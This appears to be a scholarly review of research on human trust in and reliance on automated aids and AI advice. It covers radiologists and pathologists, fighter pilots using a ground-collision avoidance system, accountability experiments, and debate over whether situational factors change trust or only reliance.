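*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with advice that was correct in six and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the experimenters told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

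Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points lower when they thought it came from an AI (p = .001). The other physicians rated it 0.22 points lower, which was not a significant difference (p = .165). These two effects do not differ clearly from each other (p ≈ .16), so the results do not establish that expertise makes people distrust AI. The label also had no significant effect on the accuracy of either group's diagnoses, even though the radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labeled as AI.

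The radiologists were better at judging the advice. They rated wrong advice a full point lower than correct advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). Even so, 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both of the cases with wrong advice and another 28% got both right, compared with 42% and 17% of the other physicians. These figures imply that the radiologists were correct on about 50% of these cases and the other physicians on about 38%. But nobody diagnosed the cases without advice, so the radiologists may have done better because they were better at diagnosis, not because they resisted the advice.

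### Mammograms and brain scans

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions for the first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

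| Experience | Correct with a correct suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, while the very experienced readers did much better with wrong ones. This looks like better reliance, but a simple model shows that less reliance could produce the same figures. Suppose a reader adopts the suggestion on a share f of cases, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise gives an independent answer that is correct with probability a. Then:

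accuracy with correct advice = f + (1 − f) × a

accuracy with wrong advice = (1 − f) × a

The difference between the two is f. By this model, the inexperienced readers adopted 60% of the suggestions and the very experienced readers 37%. Solving for a gives an independent accuracy of 49% for the inexperienced readers and 72% for the very experienced ones. The very experienced readers might therefore have followed fewer suggestions and been better at reading mammograms, without being any better at telling good suggestions from bad.

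The same calculation gives a different result for the chest X-ray experiment. The radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians were 38 points more accurate. The two groups therefore seem to have followed the advice about equally often, and the radiologists were more accurate when it was wrong because they were more skilled.

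*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) avoids part of this problem because its nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% of readings as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. The groups did about equally well on these scans without the AI, so better unaided performance does not explain why the most experienced readers resisted the false alarms. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and the very experienced readers would have had the same result if they had ignored the AI altogether.

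### Who gains from AI

If inexperienced readers follow good advice more but are also more vulnerable to bad advice, it is hard to predict who gains overall. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without AI. The AI's effect varied widely between radiologists. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would gain, separately or together.

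Radiologists' skill without the AI did not reliably predict how much they improved with it either. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another, and found no significant link. To show why the separate sets mattered, they repeated the analysis using the same cases for both, and each extra point of unaided error then seemed to bring 0.36 points of improvement. This false link comes from regression to the mean. A radiologist who does badly on the unaided cases by chance looks like a weak reader, and then seems to improve with AI because the same bad luck is unlikely to recur.

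Experience may still affect reliance despite these results. Experienced readers have less to gain from correct advice but may also lose less from wrong advice, and the two effects could cancel out. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of experience on the gain.

Regression to the mean may have affected an earlier finding that computer aids can harm the best mammogram readers. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2023) describes a reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of data from 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms. With a computer aid, the 44 least discriminating readers detected 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six most discriminating detected 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. If those six were placed in the top group partly because of good luck on their unaided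 readings, their scores would have tended to fall anyway.

Newer medical studies also have mixed results. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved the most. But in the 2026 study itself, emergency medicine specialists also improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026) found that junior clinicians using AI did worse than senior experts using it, but only after adjustment for scan type (p = .005). This difference is weak evidence about reliance, since junior clinicians would probably do worse without AI too.

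### Answers before and after advice

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) recorded 22 endoscopists' answers both without and with AI. The endoscopists watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, and judged whether each video showed abnormal growth. The published counts for those who first answered without AI can be used to calculate how often they switched answers when they disagreed with the AI.

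| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 68% | 71% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they had been wrong | 38% (70 of 183) | 28% (16 of 57) |
| Switched when the AI was wrong and they had been right | 29% (15 of 52) | 28% (5 of 18) |

The experts were no better than the non-experts at resisting wrong advice and, if anything, accepted correct advice less often. Roser and colleagues suggest that the experts preferred their own judgement to the AI's. But the difference in accepting correct advice could easily be due to chance (p ≈ .16), and there were very few experts (the paper reports four, although the counts fit six better). This is also a weak test of expertise, because the non-experts averaged ten years in clinical practice and were almost as accurate as the experts without the AI.

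*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) found slightly more support for better reliance. Eight pathologists each judged 115 slides of larynx tissue with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. They disagreed with the AI on 32% of slides on average. This rate did not differ significantly between pathologists, so the specialists do not seem to have relied on the AI less than the others did.

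The difference appeared in the most serious errors. The AI wrongly classified some invasive cancers as less serious, but also reported low confidence in those predictions. Two less experienced pathologists followed it even when it classified a cancer as normal tissue or a mild abnormality. One specialist accepted a less serious mistake, and another replaced the AI's mild diagnosis with a more severe one that was still wrong but closer to correct. However, this comparison rests on only five occasions when a pathologist missed a cancer with the AI after correctly identifying it without the AI. Expertise also does not guarantee protection, since the pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment sometimes abandoned correct answers for the AI's wrong ones.

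### Farm vehicles

Sanchez (2006) examined expertise outside medicine in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, work that also led to a 2014 journal article. Participants drove a simulated farm vehicle and did a tracking task by hand while an imperfect automated system warned them of collisions. Sanchez treated pressing the space bar as a sign that a participant was not relying on the system. People who had driven farm vehicles were less likely to rely on the alarms than people who had not.

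This supports the prediction that experts rely less on automation, but does not show that they were right to. Sanchez compared existing groups, so differences other than driving experience between farmers and non-farmers could also have contributed to the result. Some farmers may, for instance, have learned from real farm vehicles to expect false alarms.

### Familiarity with AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied familiarity with AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

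Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, experience using it and how much they had heard about it into an index of AI background. The estimated chance of switching after advice from the AI was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% for those with the most. They conclude that people who know a little about AI tend to overestimate it, while people who know more also understand its limits.

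The switching rate combines correct and wrong advice, so the fall to 16% could partly reflect people rejecting good advice. The fall also applies to few people, because the fitted curve peaks at an index of about 0.42 and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. A more direct result is that, among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, instead of creating one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

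The practice scores come closer to measuring expertise in the task, although Horowitz and Kahn use them to measure self-confidence. People who got none of the five practice aircraft right switched their answers on more than 25% of trials after AI advice, compared with 18% for people who got all five right. There were only two possible answers and the advice was wrong about half the time, so skilled and unskilled people should have disagreed with it equally often. Skilled people therefore seem to have been less willing to switch.

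In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft and the public 52%. When the AI was wrong on the easier trials, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

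Trust in AI, AI background and practice scores did not predict these errors once the analysis controlled for group. The cadets' advantage may therefore come from their military training, but motivation, the academy's selection of cadets or the three years between the surveys could also explain it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, on 44% and 45% of trials. These figures are hard to interpret because only about half of the trials had correct advice, which implies that people "rejected" it nearly nine times out of ten. Many people had presumably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

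### Analysing data with an AI agent

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied a longer task in which an AI agent could do most of the work. The participants were twenty professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company. All of them used the same agent and described their thoughts aloud as they worked.

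The task's data did not record who had left, so participants had to invent a stand-in, and the agent tended to do this in a circular way. For example, it might count people with falling working hours as likely to leave and then use working hours to predict who would leave. The resulting model appeared to be over 90% accurate, but it had only reproduced the agent's own definition of who was likely to leave.

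Before the task, participants answered 28 questions about their expertise in seven data-science skills, covering years of experience, confidence and how often they used each skill with and without AI. Four more questions measured their trust in AI for data science and their comfort with delegating work to it. Ma and colleagues used these answers to class eight people as experts and 12 as novices, regardless of job title. Two graders then scored each person's work for completeness and validity, and the researchers tested how well participants understood what they had produced.

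| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of the work | 59% | 50% |
| Understanding of the work | 51% | 22% |
| Produced a working model with example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |

Experts more often explored the data first, broke the problem into steps and challenged the agent's choices, which left them less time to finish. Novices more often pasted in the instructions and accepted the agent's output. The difference in understanding is large, but it could still be due to chance because there were so few participants (p ≈ .12).

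Expertise helped only when people used it. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding, including one who handed the work to three more agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Eleven of the 15 models contained the circular error, and none of the four experts and seven novices who submitted them noticed it. Only two participants, both expert data scientists, recognized or deliberately avoided the problem.

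People's trust in the AI before the task predicted how confident they felt in the result (ρ = .68) and how satisfied they were with using the AI (ρ = .53), but not the completeness or validity of their work. Their behavior during the task mattered more than what they had said they would do. The more decisions they made themselves, the better they understood the work (ρ = .73), but the less of it they completed (ρ = −.59). Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said they usually were, and none was more involved.

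One novice, a designer, reported the least trust of any participant but still depended on the agent because she did not know how to do the analysis. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it," she said. "But I need to." She read through its work but was unable to find faults in it. She completed 63% of the task, but rated her confidence in the result at 1 out of 5 and her mental load at 4. Her case shows how a lack of expertise can increase reliance without increasing trust, because the person has no other way to do the task.

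Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. The participants came from one company and did one task, and the researchers measured expertise only by self-report.

### Trust, self-confidence or the ability to check

Expertise does not seem to change trust in a consistent direction. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study thought less of advice from an AI, whereas the more expert participants in Ma and colleagues' study trusted AI more (r = .51). Part of this correlation may come from the expertise questionnaire, which asked how often people used AI for data science, since people who use AI often are likely to trust it.

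Experts are often more self-confident, but that alone would not help them use advice well. In Roser and colleagues' study, experts were more confident than non-experts whether or not they had performed well. If reliance depends on trust minus self-confidence, this extra confidence would make experts rely on the AI less, and they would reject good advice as well as bad. Ma and colleagues' results cannot separate the effects of knowledge and self-confidence, because their measure of expertise included both.

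Where experts did rely on AI more appropriately, the most plausible explanation is that they could check its work. This fits the radiologists' lower ratings of wrong advice and the two data scientists who recognized the circular model. It would also explain why expertise helped so little when people did not examine the AI's work.

Expertise may also change how much trust affects reliance. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) examined why trainee radiologists changed their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Sometimes they did so because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and about as often because they trusted it more than their first judgement. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. People who cannot check advice have to decide whether to believe it, so trust should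 predict their reliance more strongly than an expert's, unless, like the designer, they have no real choice.

An experiment could test whether expertise in a task changes reliance on advice by having radiologists and pathologists each judge both X-rays and biopsies, with equally accurate advice for both. Each person would be an expert on one task and a novice on the other, so differences in age, temperament and attitudes to AI could not explain a change in reliance between the two. The experimenters would collect a first answer and ratings of trust and self-confidence before giving any advice. They would make some of the advice wrong.

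## Organizational setting

The organizational setting is the rules, supervision, colleagues and accountability around the person using the automation. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it. The report *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, treats organizations as one of three influences on this bias, along with users and technical design.

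The organizational setting can change what people believe about a system, what they are held accountable for, and whether they can choose not to use it. Suppose a nurse hears from colleagues that a new alarm is useless, but her supervisor makes her justify every alert she ignores and the hospital forbids staff to mute it. She may trust the alarm less because of her colleagues' remarks, yet respond to it more often because of her supervisor and the hospital's rule.

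### Fighter pilots and collision avoidance

Researchers have studied the effect of colleagues' opinions among pilots of the F-16 fighter, which can take control from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) rolls the aircraft level, pulls up sharply and then hands control back. As Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, pilots can switch it off, so it is useful only if they accept it. Development began by 1983 and at first met fierce resistance from many pilots, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from ASASI, a society of air safety investigators.

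Koltai, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, studied 15 test pilots of an automated system that had not yet entered service. The pilots had worked with it for a median of 2.5 years. The researchers surveyed and interviewed them, watched test missions, and joined them at conferences and meals.

The pilots' trust depended partly on who had built the system and who presented it. Most of them strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers, and they said their good opinion of these teams had raised their trust in the system before they flew with it. They also said they were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it than if a manager or an engineer did.

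Rumours had the opposite effect. One rumour was that Auto-GCAS had failed to prevent a crash, although the aircraft that crashed did not have it. Some pilots thought they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used a different system with a similar name. A pilot could therefore distrust Auto-GCAS for faults it never had.

Pilot culture also affected whether pilots thought they needed help. Some decision makers still believed that "good pilots don't crash", so the system's advocates presented it as an improvement for combat as well as for safety. Several pilots said it would benefit their colleagues but they did not need it themselves. This resembles the comparison of trust with self-confidence, but the comparison is misleading here because the system is meant for moments when the pilot is disoriented, overloaded or unconscious, and a pilot's skill when alert does not predict what they can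 do in those moments.

The system's design mattered at least as much as its reputation. Lyons and colleagues, who report on the same test pilots, found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The developers had asked pilots to fly towards the ground, pull up when they reached their own limit and rate their anxiety. They then set the system to act only about 1.5 seconds before it would be too late, by which time a pilot would normally have pulled up already. Even a pilot who doubts that the system would work every time has reason to leave it on, because it hardly interferes until it is needed.

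Pilots can rely on the system by changing how they fly, as well as by switching it on. Three of the 15 pilots said that having it would change how they flew, and one had felt more comfortable flying lower. A log of whether the system was on would not record this. The pilots also disagreed about a display in which two arrowheads move together as a crash approaches. Some feared that it would tempt pilots to fly closer to the ground. Pilots who tested the system during development typically wanted the display off by default, while those who tested it for operational use typically wanted it on.

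### Trust before and after introduction

Eleven of the test pilots marked their initial and final trust on a graph, against how capable they thought the system was. Most began with less trust than its perceived capability justified, but by the end only a small gap remained. Koltai and colleagues attribute this gap partly to training that teaches test pilots to be sceptical. However, the pilots marked their initial trust from memory, so those who had come to like the system may have exaggerated their early doubts. The pilots had also helped to develop the system, which may have made them view it more favourably than other pilots would.

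The Air Force began using the system across its fleet in September 2014, and researchers planned a four-year field study at bases in the United States and abroad, according to *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015), an article from the Air Force's basic research office. By February 2015, the press was reporting that the system had saved its first F-16, over Syria. Slides published by ASASI, which the Air Force cleared for release in 2017, list four confirmed saves. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the manufacturer's later count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved.

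Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of the field study. The pilots generally thought well of the system and trusted it appropriately, citing saved lives among their reasons. When something went wrong, they tended to blame the hardware. They also said that activations did not harm reputation, which surprised the researchers because an activation can mean either that a pilot nearly crashed or that the system intervened needlessly.

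The two studies suggest that trust grew as the system proved effective, but they do not measure how much its introduction changed trust. Koltai and colleagues studied test pilots who knew the system well, while Ho and colleagues studied operational pilots, so a difference between the studies could come from the type of pilot rather than the passage of time.

Saves and reputation also give pilots information about the system. A pilot who hears of a save learns that Auto-GCAS can work, so any resulting change in trust is partly a change in learned trust. The organization affects how much of this information reaches pilots. If one squadron briefs its pilots after every save and another never mentions saves, their pilots may trust the same system differently. A count of saves is incomplete evidence because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

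Even the preference for hearing from a fellow pilot may be partly a judgement about whose word is better evidence. A pilot who has flown with the system knows things about it that a manager does not, and would share the danger if it failed.

### Realism and control

Field studies can reveal influences that an experimenter would not think to include, such as the rumour about the crashed aircraft. They also involve people whose careers and lives are at stake. But Auto-GCAS pilots encountered the rumours, the saves, the briefings and the system itself over the same period, so interviews cannot show how much each changed their trust. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not support causal conclusions.

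An experiment inside the organization could combine some of the advantages of both. The Air Force could randomly assign squadrons to hear the same briefing about a new system from either a fellow pilot or an engineer. Researchers would collect trust ratings before and after the briefing and record how often pilots switched the system off.

Such an experiment would need many squadrons, because pilots in the same squadron talk to each other and come to share opinions. The effective number of participants is:

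effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of pilots, m is the number in each squadron and r is the correlation between the ratings of pilots in the same squadron. With 20 squadrons of 30 pilots and a correlation of only 0.1, the 600 pilots would provide about as much information as 154 pilots whose ratings were independent.

### Social norms

Colleagues can also change how people use a system without changing what they think of it. In *Expert decision support system use, disuse, and misuse*, Workman (2005) applied Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour to systems that advise people on decisions. The theory holds that people's intentions depend on their attitude to an action, on social norms (what they think others expect of them) and on how much control they feel they have. Workman linked social norms to both use and misuse of the systems, so pressure to use a system does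 not ensure that people use it well.

A simple version of the theory is:

intention = a × attitude + b × norm + c × control

Suppose two employees both give their attitude to using an aid a low rating of 3 out of 7 and rate their control over using it at 5. The first works in a team that avoids the aid and rates the norm at 2, while the second works in a team that expects everyone to use it and rates the norm at 6. With invented weights of 0.4 for attitude, 0.4 for norms and 0.2 for control, the first has an intention score of 3.0 and the second 4.6, so the second is more likely to use the aid despite having the same attitude to it.

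Gallivan, Spitler and Koufaris (2005), in *Does Information Technology Training Really Matter?*, argue that training, technical support and resources do not fully explain how much employees use technology, and that researchers should also consider coworkers' influence. But a correlation between coworkers' use is hard to interpret. People in the same office may use a program equally often because they copy each other, or because they have the same work and manager.

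### Accountability

People are accountable when they expect to have to justify their actions. Research on people working together suggests that accountability encourages more complex thought and reduces some biases. But in a thesis on accountability, Wilkins notes that there is surprisingly little research on its effects when people work with automation.

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier did much of the early work on this. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target, watched gauges and followed an aircraft's position on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

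The aid did not announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events (omission errors), compared with 0.18 among students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (commission errors). The students do not seem to have made these errors because they overestimated the aid. They thought on average that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they also underestimated how often its instructions were correct.

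Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability would reduce such errors. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors, but accountability for response time or for the tracking task did not have the same benefit. This makes sense because checking an instruction against the gauges improves accuracy but slows responses and takes attention away from tracking. A manager who wants employees to catch an aid's mistakes should therefore not judge them mainly on speed.

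In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that imposing accountability on airline pilots did not significantly change their performance in simulated flights with opportunities for automation-related errors. Pilots already answer for their passengers' safety, so being held accountable by an experimenter may have added little. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and conscientiousness may explain both the feeling of accountability and the extra checking.

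Accountability may matter most when an aid is unreliable. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify friends and enemies in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but this difference did not appear among students who were held accountable. The result needs a larger test because there were only about 13 students for each combination of reliability and accountability.

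Accountability can make people cooperate more with a machine. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins asked 40 people to manage resources alongside an AI agent, and the half who expected to justify their strategy shared more with it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, suggest why accountability could either raise or lower reliance. Managers who must justify a figure to others may rely more on an algorithm because they expect those people to see the algorithm as objective. They may also examine its advice more critically and be put off by its errors.

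The direction may depend on which mistakes the organization punishes. Suppose an employee must accept or reject a recommendation, and thinks that it has a probability q of being wrong. Let A be the blame for accepting a wrong recommendation and R the blame for rejecting a correct one. The employee expects less blame from rejecting it when:

q × A > (1 − q) × R

If the two mistakes bring equal blame, the employee should reject any recommendation that is more likely wrong than right. If the company excuses mistakes that followed the software's advice, so that A is 2 and R is 10, the employee should reject a recommendation only when q is above 83%. If the company blames people mainly for following bad advice, so that A is 10 and R is 2, the threshold falls to 17%. An employee who thinks a recommendation is 60% likely to be wrong would accept it under the policy that excuses following the software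 and reject it under the other two, even though their trust in the software is the same in all three cases.

These experiments mainly show effects on errors and behaviour. Accountable people may have made fewer errors because they trusted the aid less, or because they checked it more while trusting it just as much. The second explanation is plausible because people in Skitka's experiment gave low estimates of the aid's reliability but still failed to check it.

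### When use is compulsory

In this hypothetical example, an insurance assessor is good at her job and distrusts her company's new AI tool. The tool recommends whether to pay each claim, and the company requires assessors to open it every time. The assessor could do the work without help, unlike the designer who needed an AI agent for analysis she could not do herself. The invented figures below compare the assessor with a colleague who trusts the tool.

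| | Assessor who distrusts the tool | Assessor who trusts the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 2 | 6 |
| Claims for which they open the tool | 100% | 100% |
| Claims they also read in full | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong recommendations they accept | 10% | 60% |

A company's usage figures don't distinguish employees who trust a tool from those who use it only because the company requires it. If use rises from 40% to 100% after the requirement, the increase shows that employees obeyed the rule, not that they came to trust the tool.

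The assessors still choose how carefully to check the tool's output and whether to follow it, so these choices are better evidence of trust. If the company also punished them for rejecting recommendations, even their acceptance rates would be weak evidence of trust. How carefully they check would be a better sign, but an assessor who trusts the tool may still read every claim if an auditor will ask about it later.

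Workarounds can show that someone uses a tool only as a formality. The assessor might decide each claim from the documents, then open the tool for two seconds so that the log shows she used it. Timestamps would reveal this, but she might do the same with a tool she trusted if it were slow or awkward, so the company would have to ask her why.

Complaints can reveal particular faults, such as a tool that keeps misreading one type of invoice. A lack of complaints is harder to interpret, since employees may be satisfied, afraid of looking difficult, or convinced that nobody will act on what they say. They may also overstate their trust in a survey that records their names. Anonymous ratings would be more candid, and a code known only to outside researchers could link them to records of when employees checked or accepted the tool's output, without letting managers identify anyone.

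## Do these conditions change trust or only reliance?

When the insurance company makes its assessor open the tool for every claim, her use of it changes but her trust does not. A sceptic could say the same about workload, time pressure and every other situational factor, on these grounds:

- Trust is a belief about the system.
- When only the situation changes, the system stays the same, so there is nothing new to learn about it.
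- A reasonable person changes a belief about something only after learning something new about it.
- A reasonable person's trust therefore stays the same when only the situation changes.
- If that person's reliance changes, the cause must be something other than trust.

If these premises are true, it follows that "situational trust" is a misleading name for conditions that change only behaviour.

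### Whether trust is a belief about the system

People seem to base their trust largely on what they believe about the machine. In Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), operators ran a simulated process-control system, and their trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

Lee and See, however, place trust between beliefs and intentions. They treat trust as an evaluation of beliefs, and a person can evaluate the same belief differently on different occasions. For example, someone who believes that a lift jams once in ten thousand trips may be content with that until they have to take it with a woman in labour. Their belief about the lift is the same, but the lift no longer seems reliable enough.

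Questionnaires may miss a change of this kind. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* sorts measures using a model from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). Two of the model's six components are trust itself and perceived trustworthiness, which is how able, principled and well-meaning the other party seems. Many questionnaires mainly measure perceived trustworthiness, and several statements in the Checklist for Trust closely match its three parts. Ratings on such a scale might hold steady even if the person has become less willing to depend on the system.

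### Trust as an expectation about a goal

The main reply to the sceptic starts from Lee and See's definition, in which trust concerns whether something will help a person achieve a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. All three vary with the situation, so trust can too. A traveller may trust a translation app when ordering lunch but not when reading a lease, although the app is the same and she has learned nothing new about it.

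The sceptic can answer that the traveller's beliefs have not changed either. She thought all along that the app was good with menus and poor with contracts. Her beliefs can be written as a function:

h(s) = the probability that the system will help the person reach their goal in situation s

If h(lunch) is 0.95 and h(lease) is 0.60, the same function gives a different value on each occasion. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what "trust" means. The situation can change trust, even in a perfectly reasonable person, if the word means the value for the present situation, but not if it means the whole function. Lee and See's definition fits the present-situation meaning better because it mentions the situation.

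This reply works only for conditions that change how likely the system is to help. A good mood does not make an alarm more useful, so it should not change a reasonable person's trust in the alarm. Workload is a less clear case. A busy operator, like one facing a deadline, can be less accurate than an aid they would outperform if free to concentrate. Busy operators should answer "Is this aid accurate?" as they did before, but answer "Will this aid help me?" more favourably.

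Some research supports the idea that trust depends on the goal and the situation. *Reconceptualizing Trust* (2017), a George Mason University dissertation, found that a three-way interaction of goal importance, reliance and uncertainty predicted trust best, meaning that how much each mattered depended on the other two. But this model treats reliance as a source of trust, whereas trust is usually thought to lead to reliance. If people come to trust what they already depend on, as Sheridan suggested, being forced to rely on a machine could raise their trust in it afterwards.

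Trust between people also varies with the situation. Weiss, Michels and colleagues (2021) collected reports of more than 4,500 everyday interactions from 427 people. Trust was high on average but varied considerably with conflicts of interest, uncertainty about information and imbalances of power. It also varied with how people saw the other person. People deal with different partners during a day, so these results do not show how much trust in the same partner would vary from one situation to another, which is the question for automation.

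*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice from AI, gives the reply less support. It tested whether the stakes or the uncertainty of the outside world changed how people's judgements of the advice, such as its quality and safety, affected their trust. Neither had a significant effect on this link (p = .104 for both). These tests don't show whether higher stakes raise or lower trust overall.

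Research suggests that trust and reliance are related to different kinds of risk. According to *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, the perceived risk of the situation affects what people do with automation, while "relational" risk, the risk of dealing with a particular partner, has a strong negative relationship with trust. For example, a driver may think a mountain road is dangerous without trusting the car's brakes any less. Pearson and colleagues built on a 2012 experiment by Lyons and Stokes in which people relied more on automation when the risk was higher, but that experiment did not measure trust.

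### The same system can look different

Even when a system stays the same, people can learn new things about it, and their situation may affect what evidence they see. A busy operator may check fewer of an aid's warnings, as Karpinsky and colleagues proposed, or overlook more of its errors. The sceptic's second premise is therefore false as it stands.

How much a success raises trust can also depend on the situation. In the experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, people gave an answer, saw a recommendation and then gave a final answer. A correct recommendation raised their trust more when it corrected a mistake than when it confirmed an answer they already had right (p < .001). Wrong recommendations lowered trust by slightly different amounts in people who had been wrong from the start and people who had switched from a right answer to a wrong one, but the difference was not quite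 significant (p = .07).

A harder task could raise trust in this way even if the aid's accuracy stayed the same. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 trials and its errors are unrelated to the person's. On an easy task, where the person is right 90% of the time, the aid corrects about eight mistakes and confirms 72 right answers. On a hard task, where the person is right half the time, it corrects about 40 mistakes and confirms 40 right answers. If each correction adds three units of trust and each confirmation adds one, they add 96 units in total on the easy task and 160 on the hard one.

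A change of this kind is learned trust, even though the situation produced it, so it should outlast the situation. An operator who came to trust an aid during a hard week should still trust it more in the easy week that follows. If trust merely reflects how useful the aid is at the moment, it should return to its earlier level as soon as the workload drops. Experimenters could distinguish these possibilities by collecting trust ratings before raising the workload, while it is high and after lowering it again. Most workload experiments instead compared one block at each level.

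The remaining premise is that people are reasonable, which may not be true. Mood is the best test of this because it doesn't affect what a machine can do. The experiments on mood found little lasting effect on trust, so this premise has held up better than the other two.

### Where self-confidence belongs

Researchers also disagree about what counts as trust, and their definition can determine in advance whether a condition counts as changing trust or only reliance. Hoff and Bashir list self-confidence among the internal factors of situational trust. Lee and Moray treated it as a separate variable that people weigh against trust, and researchers such as Holland and Neyedli still measure the two separately.

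In Patton's third experiment, when the number of ships rose from 2 to 15, self-confidence fell by almost a point, trust stayed level and people used the aid more. Researchers who define trust differently could describe this result in three ways.

| What counts as trust | What happened to trust | Explanation for the extra use |
|---|---|---|
| An opinion of the system, with self-confidence kept separate | It stayed level | Self-confidence fell, so reliance rose without a rise in trust |
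| An opinion of the system relative to oneself | It rose | Trust carried the effect of difficulty |
| Behaviour that shows trust | It rose | None, because use and trust are the same thing |

Raees and Papangelis describe a common approach that uses the last definition, in which researchers treat agreement with an AI as "demonstrated trust". Under this definition, anything that changes reliance must also change trust.

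Hoff and Bashir's diagram can be read in two ways. If self-confidence is a cause of situational trust, then a fall in self-confidence should change people's trust ratings, and an experiment can show that it does not. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, read the model causally and expected external factors such as the type of task to affect situational trust. If self-confidence is instead part of what situational trust means, then a change in self-confidence is by definition a change in situational trust, and no experiment could show otherwise.

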